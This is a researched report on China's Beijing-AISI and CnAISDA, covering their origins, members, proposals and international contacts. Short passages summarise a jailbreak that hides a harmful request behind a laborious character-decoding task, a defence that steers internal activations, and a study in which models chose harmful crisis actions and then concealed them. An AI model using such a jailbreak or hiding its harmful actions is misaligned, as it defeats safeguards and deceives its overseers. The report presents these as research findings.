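# Beijing-AISI and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA)

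## How Beijing-AISI and CnAISDA came about

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) are two Chinese bodies that work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Beijing-AISI is a research institute under the Beijing city government. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has led it since its launch in September 2024. CnAISDA is a network of eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Since February 2025, it has presented itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Some observers thought in late 2024 that Beijing-AISI was trying to win that role, but it is not one of CnAISDA's eight members.

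### AI safety institutes and the international network

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets standards for the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work, lists three core functions of these early institutes: technical research, standard-setting, and cooperation at home and abroad. The institutes focus particularly on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or an inclination to use them. For example, the British institute planned to test whether language models make it easier for novices to launch cyberattacks.

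The label "AISI" covers very different organisations. The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (Elmgren and Guest, November 2024) pointed out that the European Union's AI Office represents the EU at meetings of AISIs, even though it is a regulator that does almost no research. A government that wanted an AISI in 2024 therefore had no fixed template to copy, and people who hoped to run one could argue about what it should be.

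A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the Bletchley Park summit, and China signed the closing declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI systems. China also sent representatives to the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the statement in which other governments declared their ambition to build a network of AI safety institutes.

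That network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common testing practices (with joint tests where appropriate), shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

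China received no invitation, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings. Nobody involved has publicly explained why. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, collects guesses observers made in private: Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly to create an institute, the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then being excluded.

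The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation. Kenya and Australia were founding members of the network although neither had an institute in November 2024, and Kenya had not signed the Seoul statement either. The network's definition of its membership also included "government mandated offices", a description that plenty of existing Chinese bodies could have met. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that if Beijing believed Washington could keep it out anyway, it had less reason to found an institute on a Western model. DigiChina still judged that the missing institute was part of the obstacle. That seems right, because without one, foreign governments had to work out for themselves which Chinese organisation had the authority to talk to them.

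### Beijing-AISI

By the time the network met, the city of Beijing had an institute with "AISI" in its name. Several bureaus of the municipal government set it up on 3 September 2024, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. The Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's research partners, names the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor. This backing is local but substantial, since Beijing has a status similar to that of a province.

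Zeng, the director (called "dean" on some English pages), is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, known as CASIA. He works on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety, and was already one of the best-known Chinese voices on extreme AI risk. In 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council on that risk and signed the one-sentence statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and the founder of a separate Center for Long-term AI. He was still dean of Beijing-AISI in March 2026, when the World Internet Conference (2026) reported on a symposium he chaired in Beijing.

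His deputy, Wei Kai, came from a national think tank, although Beijing-AISI was a municipal body. Wei directs the AI research institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the industry ministry and has tested AI products since 2018.

Beijing-AISI's own page lists risk monitoring, evaluations, safeguards, ethics and governance as its research fields. It also lists two ongoing projects with partners: a system for evaluating the ethics and safety of AI, and what it calls "Safe AI Foundational Models", meaning large general-purpose models. The profile at the Liu Chao Lab adds strategic research on long-term risks, links between researchers, industry self-regulation and government oversight, and contributions to "national strategies" and international exchange. For this work, the institute invited research teams from the Chinese Academy of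 Sciences, Peking University, CAICT, Beijing Normal University and Tsinghua University, and formed partnerships with companies such as the AI security firm RealAI.

Some of its early papers deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. One paper describes an attack that gives the model a laborious task, such as decoding text from a map of characters, and hides a harmful request behind it. The effort this task requires keeps the model's safety training from taking effect. The method works on models of various sizes and needs no access to their internals.

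A second paper, *Jailbreak Antidote*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes a defence. A language model computes long lists of numbers, its internal states, as it answers a prompt. The researchers shift about 5 per cent of these numbers while the model is running. Varying the shift makes the model more or less cautious without retraining it or lengthening the prompt. This control matters because a model that refuses too readily is of little use for ordinary work. The researchers tested the method on nine models against ten kinds of attack, compared it with six other defences, and reported large gains in safety with little loss on harmless tasks.

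That paper came out as a preprint on 3 October 2024, one month after Beijing-AISI's launch, so the research must have begun before the institute existed. Its co-authoring institutions included CASIA's parent academy and Zeng's Center for Long-term AI. At least at first, then, Beijing-AISI was partly a new name for groups that Zeng already ran or worked with.

There is less evidence that Beijing-AISI does the other kind of AISI work, systematically testing other developers' models. Singer and colleagues write only that it "appears to carry out safety-relevant evaluations of Chinese models". The city has also added other AI safety bodies. It announced a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance" at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, as the Liu Chao Lab reported in *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. CASIA leads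 the Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment, and Zeng directs it.

### Plans for a national body in 2024

None of this made Beijing-AISI a national institute, and China had none through 2024. Singer and colleagues found the first sign of interest in creating one in June of that year, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre that, despite its similar name, has no organisational tie to Beijing-AISI. During a panel on AI safety, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several of the Chinese panellists to speak warmly of a possible Chinese AISI.

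On 19 June Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X and called it "complementary" to the AISIs. Its website was only in English and did little more than link to work that the listed members had already published. Elmgren and Guest traced the site to Zeng through his post and the style of its web address. They doubted that the network was a hub, and noted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that it had no close connection to the government.

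In early July, Shanghai unveiled an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory at the close of its annual World AI Conference. The governance centre of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institution, founded it with a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. Two city departments, one for the economy and one for the internet, supported it. The laboratory's stated aims were research on safety standards, technical tools for governance, a "collaborative governance model" and service to the AI industry. At a conference that month, two eminent computer scientists at Tsinghua, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly urged China to found an AISI and join the growing network.

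Then, from 15 to 18 July, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets China's domestic goals roughly every five years. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" in a passage on threats to the public such as natural disasters, biological hazards and cyberattacks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, noted that the official English text used "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had used "security".

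*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that many observers at the time took this line as a hint that a Chinese AISI was coming. The text offers limited support for that reading, since it mentions no institute and doesn't specify which risks the oversight should cover. The Party's official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A provincial official came closer to an AISI's concerns in a follow-up article for the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the control of large general-purpose models. In any case, an oversight system is a domestic instrument, and a ministry or regulator could run one without a new institute.

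Beijing-AISI opened seven weeks after the plenum. Ten days later, on 13 September, Zeng spoke at a World Internet Conference seminar. *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, sets out his argument that China needed laboratories, research institutions and evaluation centres for AI safety, as well as a cooperation network connecting government, industry and academia.

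Later accounts give more weight to a talk that Zeng gave at the United Nations the same month. One of his slides presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to an AISI. That is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Zeng very probably knew of a plan for a national network by September 2024. It is unknown whether he had devised the plan or was passing on what others had decided.

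The Internet Archive first saved a copy of a website with the same Chinese name as CnAISDA in September 2024. The site's English title was slightly different, "China AI Development and Safety Network", and it named no people or organisations. DigiChina could not connect it to anyone, and reported that in late October and early November several AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its AISI equivalent. The site may have been an early draft of the official one or somebody's attempt to claim the name.

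### Were Beijing and Shanghai competing?

Elmgren and Guest wrote in November 2024 that the new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level". A month earlier, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* had said more cautiously that such institutions "may be positioning themselves" for official recognition. Singer and colleagues, whose paper draws on dozens of interviews, likewise recalled rumours, and several groups that "appeared to be making bids". The three judgements are not independent, because Elmgren and Guest helped write all three works. None of the works quotes either city or either institution stating a national ambition.

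Fewer facts are documented. Beijing and Shanghai, which are rival technology centres, founded similar bodies within two months of each other, when China had no national AI safety institute. The Beijing body chose an English abbreviation modelled on those of the British and American institutes, and it hosted the British institute for a meeting in October. There is much less evidence about the Shanghai laboratory. In January 2025, Concordia AI had seen no news of its activity since its launch.

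Local policy could account for much of this. On 26 July 2024 Beijing published a plan for using AI in fields such as robotics, education and healthcare. One paragraph called for safety testing standards, tests of ethical alignment and a system of risk warnings. Beijing-AISI's work on evaluation and risk monitoring closely fits that paragraph, and Beijing, with its large AI industry, has its own reasons to want such services. Zeng's UN slide is also hard to reconcile with a simple story of rivalry, because he put forward a network as the Chinese analogue of an AISI in the same month that his institute opened. He may have hoped that Beijing-AISI would have a leading place in the network, but that is a guess.

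The Beijing institute probably wanted a national role of some kind, but the idea that two cities were openly competing rests mostly on inference. Elmgren, Singer and Guest argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing among institutions with overlapping claims. The coalition also had recent precedents in Canada, which had already spread its AISI's work across several existing organisations, and in France and India, which announced similar arrangements in January 2025.

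CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The network's member list included neither Beijing-AISI nor the new Shanghai laboratory. Its English website described it as the body that would represent China in dialogue with AI safety institutions around the world.

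## What CnAISDA's own documents say about its members and purpose

CnAISDA has published little about itself. Its English-language website was online by early February 2025, and it shared a six-point initiative at its launch in Paris that month. Most other details come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose staff help organise CnAISDA's events and write reports on them.

### The eight members

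Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter issue on the first quarter of 2025, groups the eight members into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks.

- Tsinghua University is the hub, and CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, leads its Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, runs its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences.
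- Peking University is the only other university on the list.
- CASIA is the part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences where Zeng Yi is a professor.
- BAAI brings together much of Beijing's technical AI community and has evaluated models for safety.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. As Elmgren and colleagues point out, it used the British institute's evaluation software.
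- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is another of Yao's institutions. Its researchers contributed to a March 2025 paper that put 12 language models through 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them.
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a framework for AI security in 2018. It also works closely with an industry alliance whose safety commitments 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.
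- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry, provides research and technical services to the government. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, among them the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the military industry.

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising participant because it has little connection to AI. They suggest it may handle coordination and support, as it does for industry associations, or advocate for economic development in a group where many members care mainly about safety.

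CCID is also easy to count twice because it has several English names. One Tsinghua report uses both "China Electronics Information Industry Development Academe" and "China Electronics and Information Industry Development Research Institute". The second is close to a literal translation of its Chinese name. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang, 2025), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, includes the Chinese name in a list of organisations that released a set of safety commitments in July 2025.

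### Beijing-AISI's absence from the lists

DigiChina recorded the eight names from CnAISDA's website on 6 February 2025 and noted that Beijing-AISI was missing. Six days later, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published a slightly less precise list in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). It has the whole Chinese Academy of Sciences in place of CASIA and ends in "etc.", so there may have been other members.

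The latest known list, dated 22 July 2026, is in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), a report on a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai. It names the same eight institutions, with CASIA under its own name and no "etc." at the end. Tsinghua introduces the eight with the word "including" and presents them as the institutions that initiated CnAISDA, so the text doesn't strictly rule out a later member. But if Beijing-AISI had joined in the intervening 17 months, the report would have been an obvious place to mention it.

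No later list is known, nor is any statement by Beijing-AISI that it belongs to CnAISDA. Zeng's conference biography, Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), dates from April 2025, two months after the Paris launch. It lists his posts at CASIA, Beijing-AISI and the Beijing key laboratory, a seat on a national AI governance committee, and expert roles for three UN bodies, but does not mention CnAISDA. The omission is weaker evidence than the lists, because a short biography can leave things out, but it supports the same conclusion.

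### The people in both bodies

The two organisations do share people. In February 2025 CnAISDA's website presented ten experts, without saying what any of them did for it. Elmgren and colleagues later found both Zeng and Wei Kai, his deputy at Beijing-AISI, among the leading figures on the site. Zeng appeared under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Wei under CAICT. Zeng was still part of the leadership in spring 2026, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. (MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late.)

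The overlap extends beyond the two leaders. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* lists Zeng and several colleagues as one group under three affiliations (Beijing-AISI, CASIA and the key laboratory), without distinguishing the staff of each. Beijing-AISI also invited research teams from five organisations, of which three are CnAISDA members and a fourth, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the parent of a member.

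Beijing-AISI's leaders therefore have direct access to CnAISDA, and research by Zeng's group could reach the network through CASIA. These links don't make Beijing-AISI a member, because a person with two employers can represent one without committing the other. CnAISDA chose to present both men under their other employers, though it could have shown Beijing-AISI as a participant by giving Zeng's title as dean.

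It's harder to say how much influence Zeng has inside the network. His unexplained place on a list of ten experts could mean that he works with the network regularly or that it does little more than use his well-known name. Tsinghua's report on the launch didn't name him or Wei among the distinguished attendees. CAICT's speaker was Wei Liang, one of its vice presidents.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA held its launch on 11 February 2025 as an official side event of the AI Action Summit. Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organised the event. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, more than 60 experts took part, over 150 people registered on site and more than 140,000 watched online.

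Xue chaired the meeting and said the new body would pool Chinese expertise in AI development and safety to help implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles the Chinese government had issued in October 2023. He added that it would represent China in dealings with foreign AISIs, a role also described on the website.

Much of the day was about development. The theme was "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", and the director of an industry-ministry laboratory described uses of AI in farming, industry, shopping and healthcare. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, predicted that AI agents would become central to daily life and work. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, outlined how Chinese legislation might balance innovation against regulation. Yao mentioned "many risks and challenges" and argued that a sound basis for international cooperation on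 them already existed.

In Tsinghua's account, two foreign guests gave the plainest warnings about extreme risks. Max Tegmark, who had also spoken at BAAI's conference the year before, said that developers were pursuing human-level AI without enough research on how to control it. He wanted powerful systems to pass safety evaluations before release, as new drugs do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that the few countries with the most advanced technology needed to coordinate to address the danger of losing control over AI. He thought deepfakes and misinformation were mainly for each country to handle itself.

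### The six proposals

CnAISDA's own text was more direct about catastrophic risk than its Chinese speakers seem to have been. The document it shared at the event was titled "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". It opens with the observation that many countries have created AI safety bodies to speed up evaluation, research and standard-setting, and then makes six proposals:

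1. A global framework for governing AI safety, with the United Nations as the central place for consultation. AISIs would lead discussions of common risks and share good practice. The international community should be able to keep track of the most advanced systems and curb the spread and use of dangerous models.
2. Cooperation against misuse, which covers disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs.
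3. Cooperation against the gravest risks. Scientists and governments would agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might bring catastrophe or threaten human existence. Countries would also spend more on safety research.
4. More sharing of information among research institutions, companies and governments about safety standards, regulation and technical work, along with cooperation among standards organisations.
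5. Joint technical work, through international research networks, scientific plans, and expert panels that identify and assess AI risks.
6. Help for countries with less developed AI, so that they can govern the technology. The means include infrastructure, platforms for safety testing and exchanges on policy.

Singer and colleagues reprint the document in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ in places, most importantly in the third proposal. In English, CnAISDA asks for warning thresholds, which suggests agreed, measurable levels of danger. The Chinese text has only *yujing*, "early warning", with no word for a threshold. Western analysts have quoted the English phrase as evidence of how seriously CnAISDA takes catastrophic risk. Both versions do, however, refer to catastrophic and existential risks.

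The English and Chinese versions also differ in smaller ways. The English introduction refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese has "AI development and safety governance". In the second proposal, the English includes the manipulation of public opinion, but the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information.

Both versions urge governments to invest, encourage standards bodies to collaborate and call for new expert panels, but they commit CnAISDA to little. They set no dates and include no offer to test a Chinese model or publish the results.

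Several of these ideas resemble proposals in the September 2024 speech that Zeng published as director of Beijing-AISI. In the text available from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he asks for a global framework with the UN as "the main channel", joint preparation for catastrophic or existential risks, and international work on building countries' capacity to manage AI. The resemblance doesn't show that he drafted the Paris document, because the UN's central role and capacity-building were already part of Chinese diplomacy, and Yao and Xue had both signed international statements on extreme AI risk.

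By July 2026 CnAISDA's stated purpose was somewhat broader. The Institute for AI International Governance still described it as a collaborative network that represents China abroad, but also wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" and promote safety standards. It is unclear from the text whether CnAISDA would do any of that research itself or leave it to its members.

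### A name with several translations

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the name on Zeng's UN slide. The official English name puts "safety" before "development", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues think the change in order may be deliberate, with "safety" first for foreign audiences and "development" first at home, where economic growth has priority. The differences between the two versions of the Paris initiative lend this some support, but English usage was too inconsistent in early 2025 for the word order to be strong evidence of intent. Tsinghua's report on the launch has "China AI Development and Safety Association" in its headline and "China AI Safety and Development Association" in its last paragraph.

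Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a different Tsinghua centre, called the body by yet another name, the "AI Safety and Development Network". She used it in *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* (Fu, 2025), the text of a February 2025 opinion article for the *South China Morning Post*. She has been the body's most prominent public advocate, although Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website.

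"Network" is the more accurate word. When Fu was asked in Paris why China had no AI safety institute, she replied that it had set up an equivalent, and that a network allowed the many government departments, institutions and companies working on AI safety to take part. Her answer appears in the Center for International Security and Strategy's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a bilingual record of her remarks. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* also reports her saying that the name was meant to stress collaboration. Singer and colleagues suggest that one reason to avoid the word in English was that it invited confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

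The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it also appears in the terms for national security and cybersecurity. CnAISDA's translators have used both meanings. In February 2025, CnAISDA's website offered to work with "AI security research institutions", by which it plainly meant AISIs. The fifth Paris proposal switches from "safety" to "security" in English, while the Chinese uses the same word throughout.

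The ambiguity limits what readers can infer from the name. DigiChina notes that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's core messages, so a Chinese official could see the name as standard political language. A foreign researcher might instead see it as a promise to work on the risks of frontier AI. The Paris initiative is better evidence of such a promise than the name is, because it refers to those risks explicitly.

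### What the documents leave out

When DigiChina examined CnAISDA's website in February 2025, the association had announced no director, and it was unclear whether it would have a secretariat. Tsinghua was the main point of contact. In June, Singer and colleagues speculated that the Tsinghua figures could form a secretariat if CnAISDA created one. They found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and later that year Elmgren and colleagues still found no staff or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself. The association also had no Chinese-language website, which is odd for a body that might advise Chinese policymakers but makes sense if its main audience is abroad. Tsinghua's July 2026 description does not mention a director, a secretariat or funding.

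CnAISDA has government support, but its exact relationship to the state is unclear. Tsinghua wrote in February 2025 that China's main AI research institutions had set up CnAISDA with the government's support, and Fu said the same. Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed it at that stage. Within months, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed the government's backing, according to Elmgren and colleagues. Wang reports that the head of one of the commission's centres gave a speech in July 2025 at a conference session that CnAISDA hosted.

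This public support doesn't establish who is in charge of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues raised the possibility that the commission is its patron. The trade news service MLex called it "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit*. No published document names a ministry that supervises CnAISDA, approves its positions or pays its costs. Beijing-AISI's status is clearer, since it has a named dean and answers to a municipal bureau. A foreign institute that makes an agreement with CnAISDA cannot tell from these documents whether the other party is the Chinese government, eight institutions, or a few professors at Tsinghua.

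## What the two bodies have done internationally

CnAISDA presents itself as China's representative to foreign AISIs. But China does not belong to the main group of those institutes, which has had the same ten members since it launched in November 2024.

### The international network since 2025

The network met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It dropped "safety" from its name there and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to a UK government press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became Network Coordinator.

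In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another machine learning conference. They had just completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, run and score tests so that others can compare the results, and draw out everything a model can do. Three members also published their own papers. Canada's institute, for example, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. The network plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

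Chinese institutions work on the same problems but have no formal role in writing this guidance. There is no public record that the network has invited CnAISDA to join, that CnAISDA has applied, or that anyone has offered it observer status. Both British accounts list the ten members without mentioning China.

In February 2025 DigiChina thought that the creation of CnAISDA might help China join the network, but expected opposition to continue, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that sharpened the sense of competition. China has not joined, but this doesn't prove that the members are keeping it out in particular. The list of members hasn't changed, and India, which announced an AISI in January 2025, isn't on it either, so the network may not be expanding.

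China may also have had doubts about joining. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting in 2024, Gao Longxu wrote an analysis for Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which later co-hosted a CnAISDA workshop. He saw practical benefits in sharing test data, experts and infrastructure, but warned that the network could become an exclusive Western-led bloc whose safety standards would act as technical barriers against everyone else. CnAISDA would have had a reason not to apply if officials in Beijing shared this concern.

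### Talks between the Chinese and American governments

China and the United States held one government dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) noted that much of the agenda and the format of participation were still unclear.

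Economic officials have led the talks so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

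Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's announcement. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House called AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

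On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Such assessment is close to the core work of an AISI. A week later the November round had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

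None of these accounts mentions CnAISDA. Several of its members evaluate models and could advise the Chinese side in private, but there is no evidence that they have. Some people close to CnAISDA argued for similar measures beforehand. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy, called for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and for ways to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, which is not a CnAISDA member, also proposed incident reporting that week. Chinese experts were already discussing the idea, so there is little reason to credit CnAISDA with it.

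### CnAISDA's events in Shanghai

CnAISDA's best-documented events since its Paris launch have taken place in China, at the World AI Conference (WAIC). The conference used to be almost entirely domestic but drew more foreign visitors in July 2025. CnAISDA hosted several panels there with Chinese and international experts, under titles such as "The Global Governance of AI Development and Safety".

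Elmgren and colleagues report that the panels were well attended and covered some advanced topics, including technical verification (how countries could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI) and the systemic risk that AI agents might create. They think many people in the audience were hearing about these ideas for the first time. That would be a modest but real achievement for a body without its own staff, though more in public awareness than in policy.

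At the conference in July 2025, companies also issued a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name. These restated the Chinese commitments of December 2024, whose 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The new version was slightly longer and put a little more weight on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. The December text had closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit earlier in 2024.

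DeepSeek did not join the second round, and Elmgren and colleagues give no reason. Its absence suggests that CnAISDA could not count on the country's best-known AI developer to back a voluntary statement, though it doesn't show that the company withdrew its earlier signature. The promises are also weak evidence of safer practice. As of 2025, according to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy.

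A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure during WAIC. The co-hosts were the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank, and three Tsinghua bodies: the Center for International Security and Strategy, Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and Xue's Institute for AI International Governance.

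According to the Institute for AI International Governance, Yao opened the workshop by describing his team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that trust would come from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce.

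Xue then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, his Tsinghua colleague Xu Wei discussed safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Participants went on to discuss evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards, and the proper role of AI safety institutions. The programme was more technical than the one in Paris and overlapped with the guidance that the international network had just completed in Seoul.

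The more than 70 participants included members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and other countries, and science and technology officials from foreign embassies in China. Four of the six countries named belong to the international network, so CnAISDA can evidently attract people from member countries without having formally joined it.

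All the speakers named by the Institute for AI International Governance were Chinese, and it doesn't name any of the foreign participants or their employers. A British delegate might have been an official, a professor or a company employee, so the delegate's presence doesn't mean that the British AISI attended.

This record is good evidence of contact, but it can't show that the contact changed anyone's mind. Evidence of influence might be a foreign standard that includes a Chinese proposal, or a Chinese rule that officials revised after such a discussion. Joint testing would normally leave clearer traces, such as a named model, an agreed method and results from each institute. No evidence of either is publicly known for CnAISDA. The workshop was private, so some follow-up may have gone unreported, but the co-host that wrote the public account had good reason to mention any agreement.

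### Beijing-AISI's separate channels

In October 2024, a month after opening and before CnAISDA's launch, Beijing-AISI hosted the British AISI for a meeting. This is the most direct known contact between either Chinese body and a foreign institute. Elmgren and Guest, who reported the meeting, gave no agenda or outcome, and no joint project is known to have followed. The meeting shows that the British institute thought Beijing-AISI worth talking to when China had no official counterpart, but not that Britain recognised it as one.

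Most of the institute's other foreign links go through Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge academic who was the founding executive director of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The two lead the AI safety and governance programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the programme's institutional members are Chinese companies and state bodies, including Alibaba, Tencent, China Mobile and CAICT. Its invited experts include scholars from Munich, Münster and Brazil.

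The programme's main report proposes a global framework for AI safety centred on the United Nations, much as CnAISDA's Paris initiative does. It criticises export controls and "technological blockades", and describes the international network of AISIs as promoted by the United States. Foreign contributors include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations.

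The World Internet Conference credits these outsiders with providing content or comments. The 14-person writing group consisted of Zeng and four colleagues, two people from the conference and seven from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The report is therefore a Chinese text with foreign input, and its long list of contributors is not evidence of international endorsement of each proposal.

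In October 2025 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-chairs of a second group, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). Its founders announced it in Beijing at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, which supports it. At its launch the network issued a consensus statement on scholars' responsibilities in AI development and governance. Beijing Normal University's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network on AI Development* lists participants from UNESCO and from countries including Britain, Switzerland, New Zealand, Russia, Brazil and Thailand. The network plans joint research and scholarly exchanges.

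Both channels also include people and institutions from CnAISDA. Wei Kai of CAICT and Xu Wei of Tsinghua are in AIR Net's expert group, and Xue sits on its advisory committee. Six of CnAISDA's eight members, counting Zeng's own group at CASIA, had staff among the contributors to the World Internet Conference report. At WAIC 2026, researchers associated with Beijing-AISI appeared alongside CnAISDA in workshops and international dialogues (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

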